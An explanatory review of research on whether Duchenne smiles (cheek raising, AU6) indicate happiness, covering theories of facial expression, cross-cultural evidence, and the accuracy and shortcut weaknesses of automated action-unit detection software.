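Ekman proposed that a felt emotion triggers its own expression, which people then adjust to suit the occasion. He and Friesen called the social norms governing these adjustments display rules. A gracious loser may add a smile, and a winner may suppress one out of modesty. The classic evidence comes from Friesen's unpublished 1972 dissertation, in which American and Japanese participants watched distressing films. As Mui and colleagues summarise it, the two groups reacted similarly when alone, but with an experimenter in the room only the Japanese participants masked their negative feelings.

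Display rules can explain both kinds of error, since a rule could have suppressed a happy person's smile or added one to an unhappy person's face. But they can explain almost any result this way, so the explanation is testable only when researchers say in advance which rule applies. Display rules also offer no obvious reason why the judo winners smiled more when facing the audience, unless the rule is that winners should look pleased in public.

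In the psychologist Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, people use facial expressions to influence others, so a smile might invite someone to play, offer reassurance or seek friendship. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Crivelli and Fridlund, 2023) gives the example of a smile that comes with a long gaze, a close approach and a touch. The recipient might reasonably take this as a sign of being liked on a date, but not in a boxing ring or on a used-car lot. Happy people often have reason to send friendly signals, so happiness and smiling will often coincide. But this view predicts that a change of audience will change the smile even if the feeling stays the same.

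Paula Niedenthal, Magdalena Rychlowska and their colleagues divide smiles by their social functions. Reward smiles express pleasure or give it to others, affiliation smiles show friendly intentions or appease someone, and dominance smiles assert superiority. Reward smiles correspond to Ekman's enjoyment smiles and are the only type this account links to positive feeling.

Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Smiles*, tested whether reward, affiliation and dominance smiles look different. They showed each of 43 American students 2,400 animated faces. Every face raised one or both lip corners and made one to four other movements chosen at random. The students sorted the faces into the three types, and the researchers identified the movements associated with each type. Reward smiles were symmetrical with raised eyebrows, affiliation smiles involved pressed lips, and dominance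 smiles were lopsided, with a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip.

In a second study, 104 new participants judged whether a label fitted each animation. They were good at recognising reward and dominance smiles but much poorer with affiliation smiles, which they often confused with reward smiles. Friendly and happy smiles are therefore hard to tell apart by sight, yet an observer of a polite conversation needs to do so. The experiments show what people expect the three smiles to look like, but they did not record what real people did when they felt pleased, friendly or superior.

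The explanations make different predictions about the same two people.

| Explanation | A happy person alone | An unhappy person in company |
|---|---|---|
| Ekman: expressions of emotion, adjusted by display rules | Smiles with AU6 | May add a smile, usually without AU6 |
| Fridlund: signals to other people | Smiles little, unless they have someone in mind | Smiles if it serves a purpose, with or without AU6 |
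| Niedenthal and Rychlowska: three functions | Makes a reward smile | May make an affiliation or dominance smile |

### Smiling alone

Smiling alone seems to support Ekman's view, since nobody is there to receive a signal. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), women who watched films alone made Duchenne smiles that tracked their enjoyment. The reward smile can also explain this, because Rychlowska and colleagues allow that people may smile to reward themselves.

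Fridlund replies that people who are physically alone often have someone in mind. In his 1991 experiment, people watched a pleasant video alone, with a friend, or alone in the belief that the friend was watching it elsewhere. Company predicted how much they smiled better than their reported happiness did, and believing that a friend was also watching made people smile more. This is the best single piece of evidence for Fridlund's view because he changed the audience while keeping the video the same.

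But an imagined audience, like a display rule, can explain too much, because one can always claim that a woman who smiled at a film alone had a friend in mind. To explain the 1990 results, Fridlund would need to show that the women thought about other people more during the pleasant films, and most during the ones they enjoyed most. That is possible, since people like to share what amuses them, but then the imagined audience would depend on enjoyment, and a Duchenne smile would again be some evidence of feeling.

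*Signal characteristics of spontaneous facial expressions* (Schmidt, Cohn and Tian, 2003) compared spontaneous smiles that people made alone and in company. The lip corners took about as long to rise in both settings. This suggests that company has more effect on whether people smile than on how the smile unfolds, and it fits any view in which the same pattern of muscle movement serves several purposes.

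In Mui and colleagues' guessing game, eight-year-olds played against a computer, either alone or with a friend, and the researchers secretly rigged the last card so that every child both won and lost. The children smiled after 47 of the wins and 45 of the losses. Neither the number of smiles nor the share that were Duchenne smiles differed significantly between winning and losing. But the odds that a smile was a Duchenne smile were 3.6 times as high for children who played with a friend as for those who played alone.

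Nobody asked the children how they felt, so these results are weaker evidence against the criterion than they appear. Losing to an absurdly unlikely card may have been funny, and playing with a friend was probably more fun. Mui and colleagues suggest that some children may have smiled after losing because they were confused. The experiment shows that a Duchenne smile is a poor guide to whether a child has just won, but it didn't test whether the smile shows that the child is enjoying the game.

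Several kinds of study find that company has a large effect on how often people smile, which supports Fridlund's view. There is less reason to think that happiness has no effect, given the results from women watching films alone. Both can influence smiling at once, as the three-function account allows. An observer who doesn't know who a person is with, or who that person believes they are with, lacks one of the best predictors of smiling.

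### Reliability, specificity and a disputed review

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, asked whether facial movements are good enough evidence of emotion for courts, clinics and technology companies to rely on them. They judged whether each expression was reliable (people usually make it when they feel the emotion), specific (they rarely make it otherwise) and generalisable (both hold across cultures and situations). They reviewed six emotions, including happiness, whose proposed expression was the Duchenne smile.

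Barrett and colleagues based their assessment of reliability mainly on meta-analyses by Durán and colleagues. One of these, an earlier version of the 2021 analysis, pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and its strength correlated with the emotion at 0.31. Barrett and colleagues called this weak reliability, but Witkower and colleagues later reinterpreted the same evidence as strong by the standards of social psychology.

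Specificity matters more for reading a smile, but most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues offered the Duchenne smile as a striking example of low specificity. They cited experiments in which people made it on purpose, and *Functional Smiles* as evidence that it often signals submission or affiliation instead of happiness. The experiments support their point, but *Functional Smiles* is weaker evidence because it asked students to judge animated faces, which can't show how often real people make Duchenne smiles without feeling happy. Girard and colleagues' recordings are better evidence, since AU6 was common in smiles that came without reported happiness.

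The review concludes that people sometimes smile when happy, more often than chance would predict, but that the proposed expressions are neither reliable nor specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state. For happiness, the argument is strongest against treating the absence of a smile as evidence that someone is not happy. The judo winners and Reisenzein and colleagues' figures on jokes both show that happy or amused people often make no Duchenne smile. The argument that smiles are not specific to happiness was less complete in 2019 but has grown stronger since.

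Some defenders of basic emotion theory reply that Barrett and colleagues attack a view few scientists hold. Barrett and colleagues quote two supporters of the theory, Keltner and Cordaro, who accept that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Keltner and Cordaro's revised theory expects variation around a typical pattern, which makes it more plausible but less useful for inferring a feeling from two muscles.

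In another reply, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of expression and applied it to about six million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that people in different cultures use their faces in similar ways. But the network learned from human raters' judgments of faces, and the researchers had no reports of what the people in the videos felt. A smile at a wedding could express joy or welcome the guests, so the result fits both Ekman's view and Fridlund's.

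### Smiles outside Western samples

Evidence that people outside the West make Duchenne smiles when they are happy is limited, and some of it comes from posed expressions. Barrett and colleagues describe one study in which students in Canada and Gabon posed expressions that their friends would understand, and another in which students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed expressions for short stories. The poses gave weak to moderate support for the predicted expression of happiness. But people who pose happiness show what they believe happy people look like, and students in all these countries may have learned that from the same films and photographs.

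Fewer studies have examined spontaneous smiles. Mui and colleagues found no significant difference between Dutch and Chinese children in the share of smiles that were Duchenne smiles, but company affected the two groups differently. Chinese children smiled in 8 of 26 recordings when playing alone and in 36 of 42 when playing with a friend. For Dutch children, the figures were 26 of 30 and 22 of 32. The Chinese children also raised their cheeks about 1.5 points more with a friend, on a scale from 0 to 5, while the Dutch children's cheek raising hardly changed.

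This fits the idea that display rules vary between cultures, though with only one school in each country, it could also reflect differences between the schools. An inactive eye muscle could also have different explanations. A Chinese child who played alone with a still face may have enjoyed the game as much as a Dutch child who grinned at the screen, in which case a rule based on Dutch children would have misjudged the Chinese child.

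Adult athletes' smiles also suggest that the lack of a Duchenne smile doesn't rule out happiness. Matsumoto and Willingham had too few athletes from most countries to compare countries individually, so they used three groups: East Asia, North America with Western Europe, and everywhere else. According to Mui and colleagues, gold and bronze medallists from the first two groups tended to make Duchenne smiles when they were not interacting during the ceremony, while those from the third tended to make non-Duchenne smiles. The third group combines very different countries, so the result can't be attributed to any particular culture, but its medallists were presumably no less pleased with their medals.

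The strongest test would be to film people in small, remote societies with little exposure to Western media while they were happy. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements in such a society during emotional events. Ekman had photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s and assigned emotions to their faces based on what he knew of each situation. When other researchers later showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, the islanders matched them to Ekman's emotions no more often than chance would predict. That experiment tested how people read faces, so it doesn't show whether the Fore, or anyone else with little exposure to the West, raise their cheeks when they smile with pleasure.

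## How software detects the two facial actions

Learning to code with FACS takes more than 100 hours, and a trained coder then needs about an hour to score one minute of video. An AU detector, software that estimates from images which action units are present, can score a video in about the time it takes to play. OpenFace 3.0, which is free for researchers, takes 38 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, or 68 seconds for a minute of video at 30 frames a second. Anyone applying the genuine-smile criterion to thousands of smiles will need a program like this.

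### From a video frame to a number

Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, describe how their detector handles each frame:

1. One network finds the face, and the program straightens and crops the picture so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place every time.
2. A second network locates landmarks, such as the corners of the lips. For each landmark it estimates how likely every point in the picture is to be the right one, and the program computes a position from those estimates.
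3. A third network, which began as a face recogniser, turns the whole face into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe its appearance. The program adds the landmark positions to this list.
4. A separate layer for each AU extracts what it needs from the features. The program then adjusts each AU's result using the results for similar AUs.
5. The program outputs a probability for each AU and counts the AU as present if the probability passes a threshold, often 0.5.

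Many detectors then smooth the results over time, because a real movement lasts longer than one frame. Yin, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-modal Facial Action Unit Detection with Large Pre-trained Models*, averaged over six frames.

Some tools also estimate intensity on the FACS scale. OpenFace 2.0 estimates both presence and intensity, but its developers trained the two parts separately on slightly different data. Perusquía-Hernández, Dollack and colleagues (2020), in *Facial movement synergies and Action Unit detection from distal wearable Electromyography*, warn that the two outputs therefore sometimes disagree. For example, OpenFace 2.0 could mark AU6 as absent in a frame but give it an intensity above zero. OpenFace 3.0 dropped intensity estimation, so its users need another way to measure AU12 if they want to compare smiles of equal strength.

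### What the software learns from

Developers train a detector on frames that FACS coders have scored. The program compares its output with the coder's label for each frame and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. Two of the most widely used datasets are BP4D and DISFA. According to *UAU-Net* (2026), BP4D contains 328 videos of 41 people, with about 140,000 scored frames, and DISFA contains about 131,000 frames of 27 people watching online videos.

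These datasets have many frames but few people. *How much training data for facial action unit detection?* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2015) found that detectors based on the appearance of the skin improved steadily as the training data grew from 8 to 64 people, and that 450 frames per person were enough. BP4D has about 3,400 frames per person. A wider range of people would probably improve AU6 detection in particular, because the skin beside the eye wrinkles differently from person to person.

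The coders' labels also limit what a detector can learn. If coders sometimes mistake the bulge of a strong smile for AU6, the software will learn the same mistake. Repeating the mistake will even raise its test score, because researchers treat the coders' labels as correct.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 frames, and a coder has found AU6 in 460 of them, about the share in BP4D. The counts are invented, but the resulting score is typical for a detector.

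| | Software outputs AU6 | Software outputs no AU6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder scored AU6 | 368 | 92 |
| Coder scored no AU6 | 90 | 450 |

The most common score is F1, which combines hits (368), false alarms (90) and misses (92):

F1 = 2 × 368 / (2 × 368 + 90 + 92) = 0.80

F1 ignores the 450 frames in which the software correctly found nothing. The Matthews correlation uses all four counts, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

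(368 × 450 − 90 × 92) / √(460 × 540 × 458 × 542) = 0.63

F1 depends heavily on how common the AU is. A useless program that reported AU6 in every frame would score 0.63 on these 1,000 frames. Suppose the same real detector runs on a video in which only 100 of 1,000 frames contain AU6. If it still finds 80 per cent of them and gives a false alarm in one in six of the others, it makes 80 hits, 20 misses and 150 false alarms. Its F1 falls to 0.48 and its Matthews correlation to 0.45.

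AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the detector scores a random frame with AU6 higher than a random frame without it, so it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common AU6 is. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Researchers measure how accurately software scores intensity with the intraclass correlation, which they also often use to compare human coders. The usual version ignores constant errors, so a program that scored AU6 exactly one grade too high in every frame would still get a perfect 1.

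### How well software detects each action

By 2015, software was already good enough to describe people's facial behavior over a whole conversation. *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues) compared software with human coders on 12 action units (AUs) in recordings of 80 people talking in groups of three strangers. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.89 for the share of time each AU was present, and the Matthews correlation averaged 0.61 for frame-by-frame detection.

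The invented table shows how both can be true. The software is wrong about AU6 in 182 of 1,000 frames, but it finds AU6 in 458 frames, close to the coder's 460, because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. This is good enough for a study of how much people smile in a conversation. The criterion, however, is applied to single smiles, where errors have little chance to cancel out.

Scores for AU6 and AU12 separately are higher when the people in the test and training data come from the same dataset. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, trained a detector on part of BP4D+, the database that supplied the 751 smiles in Girard's 2019 study, and tested it on other people in BP4D+. They then trained a detector on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each of the five had been the test set. Both detectors used the same basic network, but the second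 had some additions to help it handle new settings. The last column shows the F1 of a program that reports AU6 in every frame, calculated from how often AU6 occurs in each dataset.

| Test data | AU6 | AU12 | Always reporting AU6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D+, trained on the same dataset | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| BP4D+, new to the detector | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| BP4D, new to the detector | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
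| GFT (strangers in conversation), new to the detector | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DISFA (people watching videos), new to the detector | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| UNBC (patients with shoulder pain), new to the detector | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Scores for BP4D and BP4D+ barely fell when the detector had not trained on them, probably because overlapping teams collected the two datasets and training on one could substitute for training on the other. Scores fell much further on the other datasets. Part of this decline is the F1 effect from the invented example, since AU6 occurs in half of the frames in BP4D+ but only about one in nine in UNBC. Across the five tests, the F1 score for AU6 fell by 0.17 on average, but its AUC fell by only 0.03. Even on the pain patients, the AUC for AU6 was 0.84, so the detector still tended to give higher scores to frames with AU6, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for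 these faces.

Researchers can partly correct this by hand-scoring some frames from their own recordings and adjusting the threshold. When Yin and colleagues lowered the AU6 threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 for Aff-Wild2, a large set of varied videos, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.63. A company that uses the default threshold in a new setting won't know how many mistakes it is making. Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues found in *Cross-domain AU Detection* (2019) that performance in a new setting often fell below the level that behavioural research needs.

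Hinduja and colleagues also found that scores depend on which people are used for training and testing. With nothing else changed, F1 on BP4D+ ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 for AU6 and from 0.87 to 0.92 for AU12. The average over 12 AUs had a margin of ±0.065. The best and worst of seventeen detectors published from 2021 to 2026 differ by only 0.041, so their ranking means little.

### The tools available now

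In *OpenAHBU*, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested their new toolkit and several earlier free ones on the same images. The table gives the average F1 over all the AUs in each dataset, not the scores for AU6 and AU12 alone.

| Tool | BP4D | DISFA | Aff-Wild2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Py-Feat | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| LibreFace | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
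| LibreFace 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| OpenAHBU | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

These figures are not a reliable ranking, because several of the tools were trained on BP4D or DISFA, possibly including some of the people in the test, which would raise their scores. The result for OpenFace 3.0 on BP4D is odd, because Hu and colleagues reported between 0.57 and 0.62 for the same tool and dataset. The two teams may have prepared the images or run the tool differently. Users may therefore not get the published performance, even on familiar data.

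Wu and colleagues report separate results for AU6 and AU12 only for their own models. The table shows the F1 scores of the model with the best average, tested on held-out images from datasets also used to train it.

| Test data | AU6 | AU12 |
|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| DISFA | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Aff-Wild2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| RAF-AU (images from everyday settings) | 0.49 | 0.79 |

AU6 (cheek raiser) was harder to detect than AU12 (lip corner puller) in every case. Its intensity was harder to estimate too, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 for AU6 and 0.85 for AU12 on BP4D and DISFA together. Human coders also agree less about AU6, so some of the gap probably comes from inconsistent labels. On CK+, which has only 145 test images, none of the seven models detected AU6 correctly in any image, though all of them detected AU12 in some.

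Progress on these two AUs has been slow in realistic video. On what appears to be the same set of about 446,000 Aff-Wild2 frames, Yin and colleagues' 2023 model scored 0.63 for AU6 and 0.75 for AU12, and the 2026 model scored 0.64 and 0.74. This comparison slightly understates the improvement because the 2026 model had to handle six datasets at once and used only images, while the 2023 model also used sound and speech.

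Wu and colleagues list three commercial products, AFFDEX 2.0, FACET and FaceReader, but don't test them. The companies keep their code closed and train on private data, so outsiders can't check whether a test includes faces from the training data.

General-purpose AI models that accept images can also detect AUs. *Facial-R1* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no special training, reached an average F1 of 0.60 on BP4D and 0.57 on DISFA, close to some of the dedicated tools. Three open models (LLaVA-Next, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL) scored between 0.17 and 0.41. The paper's own model, trained for the task, reached 0.67 on BP4D and 0.73 on DISFA. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what the best general models can do now.

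A model that can name an emotion may still be unable to identify the movements on a face, so a program that calls a smiling face happy has not necessarily detected the raised cheeks. One version of *FEALLM* (2025), another model for reading faces, was trained only on descriptions of emotions. It scored 59 out of 100 for naming the expression and 0 for detecting action units (AUs). A version also trained on descriptions of facial movements scored 59 for AUs.

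### Learning AU6 from the mouth

Yin and colleagues found that AU6 and AU12 had the strongest positive correlation of any pair of AUs in the Aff-Wild2 training labels. A detector trained on these labels could learn to report AU6 whenever the lip corners rise, because a smiling mouth is an easier clue than a subtle change in the cheek. Average scores can hide this problem.

A rough calculation shows how well this shortcut could work on BP4D+, where AU12 is present in 57.9 per cent of frames and AU6 in 49.8 per cent. Imagine a program that can't process the eyes at all and reports AU6 whenever it detects AU12, which it does perfectly. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the smiles from this database in the 2021 reanalysis were Duchenne smiles. If 80 per cent of smiling frames contain AU6, then in 1,000 frames the program makes 463 hits, and its F1 is:

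2 × 463 / (579 + 498) = 0.86

Hinduja and colleagues' detector achieved the same score on BP4D+ using the whole face. The real share of smiling frames with AU6 may be lower, because cheeks can be raised for only part of a smile. At 70 per cent, the F1 would be 0.75. Even so, a high F1 for AU6 on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector uses the skin around the eye.

Many detectors are built to use the link between AUs. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, describes two, ARL and ME-GraphAU, that learn how AUs relate to one another. OpenFace 3.0 also adjusts each AU using similar ones. In *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection*, Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya (2020) trained networks directly on the patterns in which AUs occur together, because those patterns strongly affect F1.

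The simplest version is a correction that Yin and colleagues applied to two AUs that their detector detected poorly. They replaced the probability of AU24, the lip pressor, with the average of its own probability and that of AU4, the brow lowerer, which often accompanies it. F1 for AU24 rose from 0.09 to 0.15. They did not do this for AU6, but if its probability were averaged with that of AU12, a polite smile that scored 0.96 for AU12 and 0.20 for AU6 would end up with 0.58 for AU6. That passes the usual threshold, so the program would report a Duchenne smile even though its original estimate for AU6 was low.

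OpenAHBU can also use its emotion prediction to improve its detection of AUs, which raised the average F1 of its best model by 1.56 per cent. Applying the criterion to the resulting AU estimates is circular, because the program could classify a face as happy from the mouth and raise its estimate for AU6 as a result. That estimate would then count as evidence that the person is happy.

Inferring AU6 from the mouth is reasonable if the aim is to label as many frames correctly as possible, because AU6 is more likely when AU12 is present and the mouth is a useful clue when hair or glasses hide the eyes. But AU6 can add information to AU12 only in smiles where one occurs without the other, such as a broad smile with still cheeks, and the shortcut mislabels those smiles.

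Some evidence suggests that detectors do learn such shortcuts. *Facial Action Unit Detection by Adaptively Constraining Self-Attention and Causally Deconfounding Sample* (2024) reports that an earlier version of its detector wrongly identified the lid tightener (AU7) together with the upper lip raiser (AU10) on one face, and attributes the error to correlations in the training data. In *Crossing Domains for AU Coding* (2020), Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues covered different parts of the face and recorded how the detectors' output changed. The detectors depended less on the relevant part of the face when tested on a new dataset than on the one they were trained on.

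### A test that would expose the shortcut

One way to test whether a detector measures the cheek or relies on the mouth is to compare pairs of smiles from the same person with equal AU12 intensity, one with AU6 and one without. A detector that measures the cheek should give the smile with AU6 a clearly higher AU6 score, while one that relies on the mouth would score both about the same. Researchers should report false alarms for AU6 separately at each level of AU12, because a program could be accurate for slight smiles yet report AU6 in nearly every broad one. They could also cover the mouth, which should hardly change the AU6 score if the detector measures the cheek.

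Frank, Ekman and Friesen's 20 matched pairs from 1993 would suit this test, although they include no smiles above level C. A better set would include broad smiles, recorded with electrodes over the eye muscle to establish whether it contracted, because coders are least reliable on broad smiles.

No one appears to have published this test for AU6. The nearest study is by Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues, who filmed 41 people during a funny video and again as they posed similar smiles during a slightly unpleasant one. Participants wore a device with four electrode channels on the sides of the head, away from the smile muscles. The researchers combined the electrical signals with OpenFace 2.0. The combined results matched human coding 81 per cent of the time for AU6 and 82 per cent for AU12. After correction for chance, agreement was only moderate (0.49 and 0.53, where 1 is perfect).

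This doesn't settle whether the software relied on the mouth. The researchers didn't match the smiles for strength, and the electrodes picked up a mixture of signals from several muscles. The researchers used OpenFace's output to decide which part of the mixture came from AU6, so any error OpenFace made by relying on the mouth could carry over into the electrical measure.

### Head angle, lighting and differences between people

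In Girard and colleagues' 2015 study of conversations, detection differed only slightly with gender, ethnicity, head angle and average image brightness, with a few exceptions. However, only 15 per cent of the participants, about 12 people, were not white, so the study could have missed all but large differences between ethnic groups. Average brightness also depends on both lighting and skin tone, so a small overall effect could hide a problem with dark skin in poor light. The results combine 12 AUs, and AU6 may be more affected by these factors than most because detecting it depends on fine folds in the skin.

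Hu and colleagues grouped photographs by how far the face was turned and measured how often software named the right emotion. OpenFace 3.0 was correct for 60.2 per cent of faces within 15 degrees of the camera and 58.6 per cent of faces turned by more than 45 degrees. A more specialised model fell from 62.7 to 57.4 per cent. Turning the head may affect AU6 detection more than emotion classification, because it hides the outer corner of one eye, while the mouth alone may be enough to classify a face as happy.

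When a face is hidden, the software sometimes gives no result. In the 2015 study, human coders could score just under 6 per cent of frames that the software could not. A confident result from a partly hidden face is more troublesome. Yin and colleagues used a program to sharpen blurry images before analysis, and it produced poor pictures when a hand covered part of the face. Removing sound from their detector lowered average F1 by 2.1 points, so some of its accuracy came from the voice. Sound may mainly help with movements of speech, but a detector that uses it could also learn to report AU6 when it picks up a laugh.

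Few studies have measured how age affects detection. Girard and colleagues' 2019 analysis used smiles from BP4D+ volunteers aged 18 to 30. A detector trained mainly on young adults will have had little chance to learn to distinguish crow's feet that appear with a smile from lines that are always there. Some detectors adjust for each person's usual appearance, as human coders do, but this requires more than one photograph.

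### Errors in detection and errors in interpretation

Software may wrongly label a smiling person as happy because it reported AU6 when the person did not contract the eye muscle. A better detector would avoid this error. But software may also detect AU6 correctly in someone who is not happy, and improving the detector would not prevent that error. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* gives evidence of this second kind of error. Its experiments found the Duchenne marker in posed smiles too, and the size and speed of the smile separated posed from spontaneous smiles more reliably than the marker did.

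The two errors can also cancel out. If an amused customer smiles broadly without AU6 and the program reports AU6 anyway, the conclusion that she is happy is still correct. Software that can't detect AU6 could therefore identify happy customers fairly well, because happy people smile more broadly.

*Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) hypothesized that software would find low AU6 (cheek raiser) relative to AU12 (lip corner puller) in liars' fake smiles. Instead, the two intensities rose and fell together in both truthful and deceptive videos. It is impossible to tell whether the liars really raised their cheeks, as many people can do deliberately, or the software estimated AU6 from the mouth.

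This ambiguity also affects research on whether AU6 adds anything to the strength of a smile. A detector that relies on the mouth to identify AU6 would make it look like a by-product of AU12 even if the two moved independently. Girard and colleagues used human coders in their 2019 analysis, so their results don't have this weakness. Studies that use software, such as the one by Manokara and colleagues, need evidence that the detector can distinguish a raised cheek from a broad smile. Good overall agreement with a human coder is not enough, because the detector can still fail on the few smiles in which the cheeks and mouth don't move together.

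## Sorting smiles into spontaneous and posed, by people and by software

People and programs can sort smiles into spontaneous and posed without detecting AU6 (the cheek raiser). A viewer may go by the speed of the smile or by a general impression, and a program can learn from labelled clips whatever distinguishes the two kinds. People's accuracy is a benchmark for the software. People also supply many of the labels that software learns from. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* reports that researchers still most often label facial expressions by having someone watch the video. A program trained on such labels will reproduce the viewers' mistakes.

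### How well people judge smiles

*Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports estimates of people's accuracy ranging from about 55 to about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a 1993 viewing experiment by Frank and colleagues, students scored 56 per cent on single clips and 74 per cent on pairs of smiles from the same woman.

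Seeing a second smile should, by itself, help a viewer only a little. Under signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, someone who scores 56 per cent on single clips should score about 58 per cent when choosing between two smiles from different people. The students did far better, presumably because they saw two smiles from the same face and could look for what had changed.

Afterwards the 80 students wrote down how they had decided. The eyes were mentioned by 35 and the movement or length of the smile by 18, while 27 gave no usable strategy. Students who mentioned the eyes were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.22), but those who mentioned the movement were not. Accuracy was highest, at 81 per cent, when students who mentioned the eyes compared pairs of weak smiles. In half of the pairs, the smile without AU6 was also unusually long or short, which should have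 been an extra clue. Students did worse on these pairs (63 per cent correct, against 68 per cent on the others), perhaps because the odd length drew their attention away from the eyes.

But the correct answer in this experiment was always the smile with AU6, so students who watched the eyes were bound to have an advantage.

In a further experiment, Frank and colleagues asked 30 other students to rate the same women on 15 scales, such as honest or dishonest and relaxed or tense, without mentioning smiles. The students rated the women more positively when their smiles included AU6, with an average of 4.41 on a combined seven-point scale, compared with 3.96 without it. Women whose AU6 smiles were easier to pick out in the first experiment tended to gain more from AU6 in the second (a correlation of 0.56). Frank and colleagues acknowledged that the clips were silent and showed little except the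 smile, so they could not tell whether AU6 still affects people's impressions when they can also judge by voice, words and gestures.

### How much raised cheeks influence viewers

A 2016 meta-analysis by Gunnery and Ruben, cited by Ruan and colleagues, confirmed that viewers rate people more positively when they show Duchenne smiles. The raised cheeks may not be the cause of the higher ratings, because Duchenne smiles also tend to be stronger at the mouth.

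In the second study of their 2021 paper, Girard and colleagues had observers rate videos of the same 751 smiles. Raised cheeks (AU6) affected how happy a person looked even after the researchers accounted for the smile's other features, although the effect depended on the situation. Since AU6 added little to what those other features showed about how happy people reported feeling, the observers apparently gave it too much weight.

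*A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* (Etcoff, Stock and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of 32 patients from a clinical trial of botulinum toxin for crow's feet. The injections paralysed the outer part of the muscle around the eye, which produces AU6, the cheek raiser. Before treatment and about a month afterwards, the patients followed the same instruction to show their biggest natural smile. Nearly all the smiles included AU6 beforehand and few did afterwards, while the average strength of AU12, the lip corner puller, was 3.19 before and 3.22 after.

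The researchers then recruited 393 Americans online to rate the photographs. The table shows the average rating before treatment and how much it changed.

| Rating | Scale | Before treatment | Change after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0 to 8 | 4.44 | −0.11 |
| Felt | 0 to 10 | 5.32 | −0.30 |
| Spontaneous | 0 to 10 | 4.01 | −0.25 |
| Intense | 0 to 10 | 4.37 | −0.24 |

All four changes were statistically significant but tiny. Happiness ratings fell by about 2.5 per cent. The patients also looked about a year younger after treatment, though no more attractive.

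This is the cleanest evidence that AU6 itself influences viewers, because the same people made equally strong smiles before and after treatment. All the smiles were posed, so viewers who gave higher ratings to the smiles before treatment were probably mistaken about what the patients felt. The effect could be larger in everyday life, where smiles are weaker and raised cheeks stand out more. But Etcoff and colleagues chose only patients whose crow's feet had disappeared completely. Two-thirds of the patients in the trial kept some lines, and their smiles presumably changed less.

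Viewers do not rely on raised cheeks alone. In *The spatio-temporal features of perceived-as-genuine and deliberate expressions* (2022), the eye-muscle and lip-corner movements appeared together both in happy faces that viewers judged genuine and in those they judged deliberate. How much people rely on the eyes may also depend on where they come from. Ruan and colleagues describe a study in which immigrants from mainland China to Canada judged smiles from their own group by strength and did not use AU6, the cheek raiser.

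### Telling viewers where to look

Ruan and colleagues tested whether instructions could improve people's judgments. They showed 68 students at Wenzhou University in China 40 clips, half spontaneous and half posed, and asked how genuine each smile was. They then told some of the students that the muscles around the eyes contract in genuine smiles, sometimes with crow's feet. They told the others that the lips rise and fall more slowly in genuine smiles and hold their position longer. Everyone then judged 40 more clips.

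Before the instructions, the students were right about 66 per cent of the time, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the students who watched the mouth were right 78 per cent of the time, while those who watched the eyes were right only 61 per cent of the time.

AU6 was a good clue to which smiles were spontaneous. FACS coders found more than a trace of it in most of the spontaneous smiles and few of the posed ones, so anyone who could see it reliably would have done very well. Ruan and colleagues concluded that the students could not. Both kinds of smile were strong, with an average AU12 intensity of about 4 (level D), and at that level AU12 alone can produce the crow's feet the students were looking for. Perron and Roy-Charland describe a similar finding from Manera and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, where the time people spent looking at the eyes did not explain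 who recognised smiles well.

The mouth instruction worked, but it might not help with smiles filmed elsewhere. All the clips came from the UvA-NEMO Smile Database, and an earlier study with one of the same authors, *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, had measured the lips in that database. The students were therefore told how the two kinds of smile differed in the collection used to test them.

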